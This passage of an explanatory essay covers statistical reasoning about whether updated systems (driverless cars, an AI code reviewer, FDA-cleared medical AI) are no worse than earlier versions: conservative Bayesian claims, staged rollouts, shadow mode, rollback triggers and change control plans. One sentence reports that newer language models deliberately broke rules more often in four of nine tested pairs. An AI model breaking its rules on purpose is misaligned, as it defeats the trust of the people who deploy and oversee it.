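Salako and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that could support an improvement claim, three for a changed system and three for an unchanged system that moves to a different use. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but when the use changes, the two sides of the square represent the old and new uses.

| Evidence | Reason to expect no deterioration | What might go wrong |
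|---|---|---|
| Better development methods | Teams that use the new methods usually build more reliable systems | The old version was unusually good, or the new one is unusually poor |
| Repair of known defects | Some of the old failures can no longer happen | The repair introduces a new defect |
| An added safety monitor | It can stop failures that the old system would have let through | The addition causes failures of its own |
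| Stress tests aimed at known hardware limits | The tests include more of the demands that strain the hardware than real use does | Engineers chose the wrong demands, or the test generator has a fault |
| Stress tests based on experience with earlier software | The tests include more of the demands on which similar software often failed | This system has different weak points |
| A move to gentler conditions | The product has done well under harsher ones | The new conditions turn out to be harder for this product |

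Stress testing works because a failure rate is a weighted average. If qᵢ is the probability of failure on a demand of type i, and tᵢ is the share of demands of that type, then the overall failure rate is Σ tᵢqᵢ. Increasing the share of difficult demands therefore increases the rate.

Suppose the AI reviewer misses 1% of subtle defects and 0.1% of obvious ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it misses 0.55%. If only a tenth of defects in ordinary use are subtle, it misses 0.19% of them overall. The test result is therefore a cautious estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, provided that the reviewer really is worse at the defects that people consider subtle. If engineers know this only from experience with other reviewers, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that the expected miss rate in use is no higher than the expected rate in the test.

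### Three meanings of "95% sure"

An assessor who is "95% sure that the new version is no worse" might mean several things. Salako and colleagues compare the consequences of different wordings, including these:

- The new version is no worse than the old one, with 95% probability.
- The old version meets the required limit and the new one is no worse, with 95% probability for both together.
- The new version is no worse with 95% probability if the old one is very good, and with the same probability if it is mediocre or poor.

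They apply these claims to an autonomous car that must have fewer than 1 fatal event per 100 million miles. After 75.5 million miles without a fatality under the old conditions, the first claim gives the least confidence that the car will meet this limit under the new conditions, the third gives more, and the second gives the most. If the old record is a hundred times as long, the third gives more confidence than the second.

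The assessor therefore has to decide which wording the evidence supports before calculating the result. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever gives the most favourable answer.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

Under the first wording, a longer failure-free record for the old version eventually counts against the new one. In the car example, the developer is 90% sure that each version meets a design goal of 1 fatal event per 10 billion miles, and 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. Because the new version has not yet driven, the worst prior has only four possibilities. The table shows how their probabilities change as the old version drives without a fatality. I calculated these probabilities from the paper's formula.

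| Possibility | Before any miles | After 1 mile | After 460 million miles | After 50 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions exactly achieve the design goal | 85% | 89.5% | 94.1% | 10% |
| The old version fails on every mile and the new one achieves the goal | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both versions are just worse than the limit | 5% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| The old version is almost perfect and the new one is just worse than the limit | 5% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 90% |
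| **Confidence that the new version meets the limit** | **90%** | **89.5%** | **94.1%** | **10%** |

The first mile lowers confidence slightly because it rules out an old version that always fails, which the prior had paired with a good successor. Confidence then rises as the record makes it less likely that both versions break the limit, and it peaks at about 460 million miles. For the other sets of beliefs that Salako and colleagues analyse in this way, the peaks are at 475 million and 529 million miles.

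After that, the record begins to suggest that the old version is better than its design goal. A car that exactly meets the goal would have only a 0.7% chance of driving 50 billion miles without a fatal event, while an almost perfect car would probably do so. But under this prior, an almost perfect old version always has an inadequate successor, so evidence that the old version is almost perfect is also evidence that the new one is inadequate.

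Hardly anyone would believe this, and Salako and colleagues expect readers to object. They give three possible explanations for an absurd worst prior. The assessor may have left out something the evidence supports, or made a mistake in turning the evidence into mathematics. The prior may also be an extreme member of a family of plausible ones, in which case disliking its consequences does not justify excluding it.

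Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, tested the first explanation by adding the missing belief. They call it unconditional improvement. The new version must be no worse with probability c whatever the old rate is, so that for every range I of old rates,

P(new rate ≤ old rate, given that the old rate is in I) = c.

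This extends the third wording from a few broad ranges to all possible ones. The assessor can no longer put all the doubt on the cases in which the old version is excellent. In their example the reversal disappears, and confidence rises steadily with the length of the old record. As that record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches

c(1 − ε)ᵐ / [c(1 − ε)ᵐ + (1 − c)(1 − L)ᵐ],

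where ε is the design goal, L is the required limit and m is the number of failure-free runs of the new version. If the new version has no runs, this is simply c. With c at 0.95, even an endless old record cannot give more than 95% confidence in an untested successor, but 100 million clean miles by the new version would raise that to about 98%.

The reversal comes from a vaguely stated belief rather than an error in the method. The repaired argument also relies heavily on c, and an assessor who overstates c can't correct the mistake by collecting more results from the old version. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a researcher who worked on the 2020 car study writes that how confident one can be after safe operation depends heavily on how confident one could be beforehand.

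An assessor needs a separate reason to believe that the new version is no worse however good the old one was. Adding an independent monitor may provide one, because the monitor should help whether the original system is good or bad. Better development methods usually don't provide one. Suppose historical data show that a system built with new methods beats one built with old methods in 95% of random pairings. If the assessor then learns that this particular old system is exceptionally good, the chance that its successor beats it is below 95%.

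### What could justify the claim for a retrained model

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had estimated c in practice. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. At that value, the AI reviewer would need about 480 clean cases, so the claim would not reduce the amount of testing the company has to do.

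The belief that the new version is no worse is harder to justify for a retrained model than for a bug fix, because nobody can list the cases that retraining leaves unchanged. Published comparisons don't support a high value of c either. In four of the nine pairs of models that Li and colleagues tested, the newer model deliberately broke rules more often.

The old version's quality matters too, because a very reliable reviewer leaves few errors for retraining to fix. A developer should therefore be less confident that retraining will match an excellent version than a poor one, which is the opposite of unconditional improvement. The reversal in the car example greatly exaggerates this effect, but the effect is real for retrained models. An exceptional record is a reason to expect the next version to do less well, but not to expect it to exceed the limit.

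A company could instead estimate c from its own history. If ten earlier updates had all proved no worse, a beta-binomial model with a uniform prior would put the chance that the next one is no worse at 11/12, or about 0.92, which would be just enough for the reviewer with 100 clean cases. But the company would have to know that none of those ten updates had raised the miss rate, which is hard to establish when misses are rare. A general trend towards fewer failures doesn't establish it. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can improve over time even though some updates make it worse, and that this is especially likely with machine learning. A forecast based on the trend won't reflect a bad update until failures start to appear.

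The claim must also cover everything people rely on, including any checks around the model. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. They tested each saved version on 2,400 trips, with and without a separate monitor that braked when it detected an imminent collision. More training did not always help, and the network from the third stage crashed more often than the one from the second in all four traffic conditions.

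The fifth stage was the safest driver on its own. In normal traffic it crashed 0.29 times per kilometre, compared with 0.50 for the second stage. But the monitor prevented only 57% of its crashes, down from 76%, because the remaining ones were harder to prevent. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the complete car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with the fifth stage and 0.154 times with the second. If the monitor had worked as well as before, the predicted rate for the fifth stage would have been 0.107.

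These cars were far too dangerous for real roads. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can happen and do not estimate how often it does. For the AI reviewer, the engineers who have learned to check for the old version's typical misses play the role of the monitor. A claim that the model itself has improved would not cover how an update affects those checks.

The best support for c is probably a comparison of the two versions on the same cases. Suppose the company runs both on an outside collection of defects that neither was trained on. The collection is harder than the company's own work, so the miss rates don't apply to that work, but the comparison may still show which version is better. If the new version corrects 15 of the old version's misses and makes 10 new errors, a uniform prior on the share of changes that are corrections gives about an 84% probability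 that the new version is no worse on that collection.

If the company accepts 0.84 for c, it needs about 190 clean cases of its own, 90 more than it has. Without the old record, it would need 198 more. It should use a lower value if the outside defects differ much from its own. It also can't count the same cases both as support for c and as part of the new version's record.

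## Releasing the new version in stages

With 84% confidence that the update did no harm, the company still needs 90 more clean cases to meet its requirement. It could hold the new version back until it has them, or release it to a small part of its traffic and build a track record there. For the second option, the company must decide how much traffic to start with and how fast to increase it.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) offers a way to calculate this for driverless cars, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) published a fuller version. The method estimates how likely a car is to complete a stated amount of further driving without a mishap, meaning whatever event the assessor most wants to avoid. It isn't meant to show that the car will meet a safety target for its whole life.

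### How far a clean record reaches

The method requires one prior belief, the probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The assessor has to base P on the design, the verification work and the tests before release. The assessor does not specify how bad a faulty system would be, so the calculation assumes the worst case, as in other conservative Bayesian inference.

Suppose the system has completed some amount of operation without a mishap, and the next stage is k times as long. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. The probability of a clean next stage is then

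[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x],

and the assessor uses the value of x that makes this smallest. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst x is about 0.69. After the clean start, the probability of a fault has fallen from 10% to about 7%. A system with that fault has an 84% chance of a mishap in the next stage, so the overall risk is 6%.

Confidence in future operation without a mishap depends only on the ratio between past and future operation. Strigini's slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, give the example of one car that drives for a year without a mishap. That year supports five more vehicle-years at the same confidence. If those are also free of mishaps, the six together support another thirty.

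The table shows how strong the prior belief must be for different stages, according to Bishop and colleagues.

| Length of next stage, relative to clean operation so far | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A clean record adds a lot of confidence that a short next stage will go well, but almost none that a very long one will. Anyone who goes straight from a small pilot to a fleet a hundred times the size is relying mostly on what they believed before the pilot.

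### A test fleet that triples each month

Nobody can credibly claim that a car driven by machine learning has no faults, so for a short trial Bishop and colleagues instead use a failure rate low enough to ignore. In their example, the decision maker is 80% sure that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so at that rate 100 vehicle-months would carry only a 1% risk of an accident. The decision maker wants 90% confidence that each stage will pass without an accident, so it can be three times as long as all the driving before it.

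| Month | Cars | Total vehicle-months at the end | Further vehicle-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine cars, the 39 vehicle-months last another 4.3 months, and the end date keeps moving later as long as there are no accidents. A single accident would wipe out the confidence. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable early on, because a car that meets its target should hardly ever crash in so short a trial.

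The first month doesn't meet the 90% standard. No driving has taken place yet, so the only support is the prior belief, and the worst-case risk is 20%.

A growing fleet also uses up its allowance quickly. In another of their examples, five vehicles in a controlled site such as a mine run for two years without a mishap. With k = 5, that record supports 600 vehicle-months, or ten more years for those five vehicles. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance covers only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the period covered at 15.4 months or more.

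Software services can grow much faster than car fleets. If a new version handles 1% of a company's requests for a week without a mishap, k = 5 supports five more weeks at 1%, but only about eight hours at 100%.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a researcher in autonomous vehicle safety, argues that this kind of reasoning exposes other road users to undue risk. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk, he rejects schemes that rely on clean mileage alone and schemes like that of Bishop and colleagues, which start from a "probably perfect" system. He says staged releases of software updates have the same problem. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a summary of his slides, concludes that safety testing without a driver in the car is unsafe and that expanding the test gradually won't fix this.

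Some arithmetic supports him. A car that kills one person per 10 million miles, roughly ten times the human rate, has a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without a death. If that record were used to justify 5 million more miles, and then another 30 million, the chance of no deaths in all 36 million would be under 3%. The trial would very probably expose the fault, but only after at least one death.

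Each update adds another chance of releasing a faulty version. Suppose each release has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The risk of a mishap from any one release is then at most 10%, however long it operates. But over twenty releases, the chance that at least one is faulty is 88%.

Koopman's alternative is to build confidence in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bishop and colleagues describe related work in which Koopman and others track "leading indicators", such as near misses, as well as accidents. Under the safety standard UL 4600, developers should likewise update the safety case with what they learn in operation. Suppose the safety case for a car relies on the car detecting pedestrians at night from at least 60 metres. If the car detects one at only 30 metres and still stops in time,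 the accident count doesn't change. But the late detection shows that the safety case contains a false assumption, which gives the developer a reason to stop before anyone gets hurt.

Bishop and colleagues reasonably reply that their prior belief has to come from the same design and verification work as a safety case, and that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". Developers already expand their fleets gradually, so the calculation can at least show when a step is too large. Strigini adds that it limits the risk to the public and presupposes extensive monitoring. The two sides hold similar views, and Bishop and colleagues present their 2022 paper as a mathematical contribution to the approach that Koopman advocates.

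That reply doesn't settle whether anyone can justify 80% or 90% confidence in a machine-learned driver before it has driven alone. If they can't, the formula's precise result rests on an unsupported premise. The objection is strongest for the first stage, when the worst-case risk equals the assessor's whole doubt, so a trained driver should stay in the car during that stage. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) similarly proposes five stages, starting with a safety driver, and each stage limits the fleet's size, area, hours and weather. To advance, an operator must meet standards for collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews. The last two can reveal trouble before anyone is injured.

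### The miles a release would need

Strigini cites a RAND calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average US driver. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing for less severe events takes far fewer miles because human drivers cause them more often. If human drivers cause b events of a given kind per million miles, the car would need to drive about 3/b million miles without one.

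| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

The last three human rates come from Waymo's safety data hub and apply to the parts of several US cities where the company runs driverless taxis. The mileages are minimums because even a very safe car will be in some crashes, including ones that other drivers cause, and each crash raises the number of miles needed.

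Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the RAND figure, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car never changes. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

In its four longest-served cities, the company drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 3.5 million a week. If the whole fleet ran one release, it would need about four weeks to cover 14 million miles and about eighteen months to cover 275 million. It is less clear how long a release lasts. Waymo (2023) wrote that one update can sometimes solve what was a challenge "just a couple of weeks ago", and gave the example of a car that had trouble in heavy San Francisco fog. This is weak evidence about the pace in 2026, but it suggests that a release may last long enough to accumulate its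 own record on injuries but not on deaths.

### What pooling across releases assumes

Waymo's published comparisons mostly combine all its driverless miles, whichever software the cars were running. The company says that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics and that recent driving makes up most of the total. It also points out that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' versions of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking, to measure its overall effect.

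Waymo asks how its service has affected crashes compared with human driving, and pooling data across releases is a sound way to answer that. The pooled crash rate is the average of all the releases' rates, weighted by miles. Treating it as the current release's rate requires assuming that the releases are about equally safe or that the current one is better than average.

The data might not show that this assumption had failed. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human rate. Suppose that rate came from 250 million miles, and a new release then drove 10 million miles with twice as many crashes per mile. The pooled rate would rise to 0.70, still 82% below the human rate after rounding. The new release's separate record would show about 13 crashes instead of the expected 7, a result that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time.

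Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release against acceptance criteria before approving it, rather than relying on the pooled record. *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (CleanTechnica, 2025) quotes the company as saying that it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant updates as to new cities and vehicles. But outsiders can't check the results for each release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examined 648 crashes that Waymo had reported to the US road safety regulator. The reports contained only three distinct software versions, and one was listed for about 99% of the crashes.

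Jang studies how insurers should price such cars and treats every release as an abrupt change in the risk they insure. His model gives each version its own effect on the crash rate and pulls the estimates for versions with little data towards the average. In a simplified form that he derives for cities, the weight on a group's own record is

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1),

where N is its number of crashes and τ measures how much the groups' crash rates vary on a logarithmic scale. If the same formula applied to releases and τ were 0.5, a release with 13 crashes would get a weight of 0.76 on its own record. With two crashes, the weight would be 0.33. An insurer with access to the miles and claims for each update could estimate τ instead of assuming it.

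The staged method has the same difficulty because its count of clean operation applies to one unchanged system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) likewise restricts its results to the periods between significant updates. Strigini thinks it "seems crazy" to treat an upgraded car as having no experience. Bishop and colleagues would count the old miles if the developer could convincingly show that the change did not reduce safety, but they left the combined mathematics for later. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses that problem by combining evidence from before a change with weighted evidence from after it, so that the new version needs less driving of its own.

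### Running both versions at once

Unlike a carmaker, the company with the AI reviewer can run both versions on every case and act only on the old version's answers, which engineers call shadow mode. Suppose the company reviews 1,000 software changes a week and one in fifty is defective. If the new version handled a tenth of the traffic, it would review two defective changes a week and take 45 weeks to collect the missing 90 cases. In shadow mode it would review all 20 each week and take less than five weeks, without exposing customers to its mistakes.

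The company still has to find out which cases were defective, so people need to check the cases where the two versions disagree and a random sample of the cases that both pass.

The company could go further and send a case to an engineer whenever either version flags it. In the earlier comparison, only 5 of the 1,000 defects were missed by both versions, so the miss rate during such a trial would be 0.5%, lower than for either version alone. The company would have to pay to run two systems, and its engineers would have to check more false alarms. Koopman's objection is much weaker here, because the trial exposes customers to less risk than they faced before.

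Only one version can steer a car at a time. If the new version would have turned left where the old one went straight, a recording of the old version's drive can't show what would have happened after the turn. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a partial solution. The company replays many driving logs in simulation, and when a test driver takes over, it can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. The result depends on how realistically the simulated road users react. AI agents that edit files or send messages raise the same problem, because their later work depends on what their earlier actions changed.

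### When to go back

Sanghi (2026), an engineer at the autonomous-vehicle company Cyngn, writes that a staged release should expand based on measurable criteria rather than optimism. He also warns that hardware differences and partly completed installations can cause problems that did not appear in tests before release. A company also needs criteria for pulling the release back, and should choose them before the release begins, because after a bad result people might be tempted to explain it away.

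A single mishap of the most serious kind is enough, as in the test fleet. For ordinary misses, the company has to balance two mistakes. Suppose it watches the new version's next 200 defective cases and compares a good version, which misses 0.2%, with a bad one, which misses 2%.

| Return to the old version after | Chance of withdrawing the good version | Chance of withdrawing the bad version |
|---|---|---|
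| 1 miss | 33% | 98% |
| 2 misses | 6% | 91% |
| 3 misses | 0.8% | 76% |

Two misses looks like a sensible trigger for going back to the earlier version if doing so is easy. But a miss may take months to discover, so the company also needs signals that appear within days, such as a sudden fall in the share of cases the reviewer flags. User complaints can help too, as they did with Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short. Waymo's 2020 paper describes a field safety programme for collecting information on possible problems after new software reaches public roads and deciding what to do about them.

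Returning to the old version is the only change after which the old record can count in full, provided the configuration is the earlier one and people use it in the same way. It also brings back every fault the update fixed, so a car that lost the fog update would have trouble in fog again. A customer who rents a hosted model may not be able to go back, because the supplier can withdraw the old version. The company should therefore confirm that it can still run the old version before it sends any traffic to the new one.

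## Approving changes in advance: the FDA's change control plans

A company that updates its reviewer every month could choose its tests, pass marks and reasons for withdrawal once, then apply them to every later version. The US FDA lets medical device makers do this by authorising a device together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists changes the maker may make later and the tests each changed version must pass. If a changed version passes, the maker can release it without another submission.

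### Clearing a device by comparison

Many moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker compares its device with a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The FDA clears the new device if it finds the two "substantially equivalent". They must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Novel devices of low or moderate risk, which have no predicate, go through the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which doesn't depend on comparison with a predicate.

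Substantial equivalence therefore gives a new product some credit for an older one, even one made by another company. It works less well when the product keeps changing. After clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. Retraining can alter any of a model's answers, so it often requires a new 510(k).

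Makers responded by selling "locked" algorithms, which stayed the same between submissions. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) say that separate submissions delayed improvements to diagnostic software. The FDA took just over four months to clear a submission for their own product, Fibresolve, a program that analyses lung scans. According to the FDA's device database, the agency received the submission on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November. Its main purpose was to add a change control plan.

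### From the 2019 proposal to the current rules

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019 and said in its January 2021 action plan that it would develop them. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may clear a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get an unsafe or ineffective device onto the market by promising to improve it later.

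The FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The procedure described in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) follows the same outline as before.

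Regulators are now extending the use of change control plans. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* covers a separate August 2024 draft on how the agency will treat the plans for devices more broadly, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists further guidance on them among the FDA's priorities for 2026. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also finalised principles for countries that want to adopt the plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* says these principles cover only software. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

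### What a maker may plan to change

A plan starts with a description of modifications. The FDA recommends that this description list a limited number of specific changes, each with a reason and a link to the test that will check it. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make the changes, and whether every customer will get the same version. If a hospital will get a version adjusted to its own patients, the plan must explain which local conditions justify the adjustment.

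Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age. A maker might also plan to retrain the device for a group of patients it previously had too little data on. All changes must keep the device within its intended use. In general, they must also not alter its "indications for use" (the conditions and patients it is for), because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new purpose.

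The FDA will consider plans for devices that update automatically, but suggests that makers set clear limits on what the updates can do. This is more permissive than the draft aviation standard for machine learning, which excludes models that keep learning in service.

### How the maker must test each change

The second part, the modification protocol, has four components that set out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. A company could write similar rules for its AI reviewer.

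| Component | What the maker settles in advance | Possible rule for the AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Where new cases come from, how experts label them and how test cases stay hidden from developers | A separate team collects the test defects and keeps them |
| Retraining | Which parts may change, and what triggers retraining | Retrain after every 500 newly found defects, starting from the same base model |
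| Performance evaluation | Measures, sample sizes, statistical tests and pass marks | No misses in 298 unseen defects |
| Update procedure | Release, notice to users, monitoring and return to the old version | Go back after two misses in the next 200 defects |

The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. If the maker compared it only with the latest version, small losses could add up over a series of updates, a problem statisticians call bio-creep. Comparing only with the original could miss the loss of a recent improvement. For example, if the first update raised sensitivity from 80% to 90% and the second lowered it to 81%, the device would still look slightly better than the original.

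The maker must also explain how it will protect the test data. Developers should have no access to the test cases. If the maker plans to reuse the cases, it must say how it will stop developers from learning too much from earlier results. The FDA also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the test reflects current patients and care.

If a new version fails, the maker should record the failure and abandon the change. It may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This rule matters because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A reviewer that misses 1% of defects has a 5% chance of catching 298 in a row. If the maker built ten such reviewers and tested each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one would pass is 40%. If only one passed, an inspector could see from the recorded failures that the pass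 was weak evidence.

The third part of the plan, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests control those risks. For each change, the maker compares a version of the device with only that change to the unmodified device. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes them all. For instance, adding a patient's age as an input might be harmless alone but cause problems if another planned change adds training data with few older patients.

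This has the same purpose as a change impact analysis in aviation, but the maker writes it before the change exists, so it has to rely more on the later tests.

### Changes outside the plan

The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained version may have lower sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) than the original device, but the drop must be less than a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as "not worse".

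In one version of the example, the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the labelling, tells users and releases the model without a new submission. In another version, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

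If the plan doesn't list a change, the ordinary rules apply, and the maker needs a new submission only if those rules require one. If the plan lists the change but the maker doesn't follow the protocol, the maker will probably need a new submission, since plans mostly contain changes significant enough to require one. Changing the plan itself usually requires a submission too.

The guidance consists of recommendations, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The maker does not have to make the changes it planned.

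### One plan and its first update

Fibresolve analyses a CT scan and reports whether the images suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. This helps doctors diagnose the disease before they resort to invasive tests. The FDA authorised the original version through its De Novo pathway. In November 2025, it cleared the device with a change control plan, using the original version as the predicate.

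The FDA's public summary lists three permitted changes: a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs besides the scan. For each, the maker must show substantial equivalence to "the prior version", using the same statistical standards as for the original device. Performance must be non-inferior. The summary gives no numerical margin or pass mark, and it does not make clear whether, after several updates, "the prior version" would mean the original or the latest version.

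Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the maker, Imvaria, report the missing numbers in their paper on version 2. This version adds a second neural network that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan, so it uses two of the three changes the plan permits. They date the plan to the original authorisation, while the FDA's summary describes it as added in 2025. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

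| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Pass marks for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: IPF patients detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | Above 30%, and less than 10 points below version 1 |
| Specificity: other patients correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | Above 80%, and less than 10 points below version 1 |

Version 2 had to clear these marks by more than chance could explain. The 95% interval for its change in sensitivity was −1.2 to +9.1 points, so a loss of 10 points was very unlikely. The interval for specificity was −0.5 to +3.7 points.

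A 10-point margin is wide for a device that detects 41% of cases, because a 10-point drop would remove about a quarter of its detections. The maker derived the margin from the uncertainty in version 1's result, whose 95% interval had a lower bound of 31%. In a sample this small, though, the fixed limit is stricter than the margin. The margin alone would let version 2 miss four of the 34 cases that version 1 detected, even if it detected no new ones. But version 2 has to detect at least 33 of the 83 cases to show at the 5% significance level that its sensitivity exceeds 30%.

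The two versions disagreed on 10 patients. From the totals, version 2 must have been right on eight of them and version 1 on two. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report p = 1.00 from McNemar's test, but this fits a comparison of how many scans each version called positive, which was 63 for both. Comparing correct answers gives p of about 0.11. That is still weak evidence that version 2 is better, but good evidence that it is not much worse on these patients.

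The result is weaker evidence about other patients. Imvaria had already used these 300 patients to validate version 1, and version 2 contains version 1's network, so if version 1 happened to do well on this group, version 2 probably will too. None of the 300 contributed to the training data, which rules out the simplest kind of leak. But their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test provides no direct evidence about scanners or treatments introduced since.

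When a patient's lung capacity measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300, the device uses version 1's network. The old results carry over in full for these patients, as they do for an unchanged part of an aircraft program. The comparison therefore tests the new combination of networks on the other 271 patients, 75 of whom had IPF.

### What carries over to the next version

The FDA's permission, the list of allowed changes, the test procedure and the pass marks all carry over from one version to the next, but the evidence of performance does not. Version 1's 34 detections set the standard that Fibresolve's version 2 had to match, but they did not count towards version 2's own total, so the old record has a discount weight of zero.

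This is stricter than aviation practice, because the FDA expects makers to verify the entire device, where applicable, after each change and again after all the changes together. A maker with a plan can therefore skip a review but still has to do the testing.

Under the U.S. Code, a later device can't use a version changed under a plan as its predicate, only the version the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. If Imvaria updated Fibresolve five times under its plan, a competitor would still have to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. In that submission, the maker must summarise the changes it made under the plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again.

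### Does advance approval give up too much?

A white paper from a society of surgeons, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, argues that without well-designed change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay getting improvements to patients. A maker that faces months of review for every fix has a reason to leave a known fault uncorrected. A plan also sets the acceptance criteria for a change before anyone sees the test results.

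The main drawback is that the FDA no longer sees the test results before patients are exposed to the update. The agency relies on the maker to run the tests honestly, record failures and stop when the plan requires it. For this reason, the FDA calls compliance with its quality rules essential. It must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the maker's methods or facilities break those rules, but for 510(k) devices it may withhold clearance only in certain cases. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) raises the question of whether the agency will reject plans from makers that have failed to control design changes in the past.

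The FDA has fewer people to support inspections, which are one way to check whether makers keep to their plans. A 2025 ProPublica analysis, cited by the FDA Group, found that the FDA had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections since the start of the Trump administration, and that its device centre had shrunk by more than 20%. These losses weaken a safeguard that advance approval relies on, though they don't show that any maker has broken its plan.

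Outsiders can check even less. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three routes to market. The agency's database marks which devices have one, so anyone can count them. The guidance recommends that public summaries describe the performance requirements for each change, but Fibresolve's summary refers only to the standards used for the original device. A hospital reading it could not tell that the limit was a 10-point loss of sensitivity. Publishing that limit would reveal little about how the software works, so there seems to be little reason to keep it private.

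It is also hard to decide how broad a plan should be, because one that names only narrow changes soon stops being useful, and one that allows almost anything gives the regulator little to assess. Fibresolve's plan allows changes to the model architecture, which is broad for a change that is supposed to be specific, so most of the protection has to come from the tests. Replacing the general language model in an AI reviewer with another company's model would be a similarly broad change. A company could allow it in advance, but only if it trusted its test to catch problems nobody foresaw when writing the plan.

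### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

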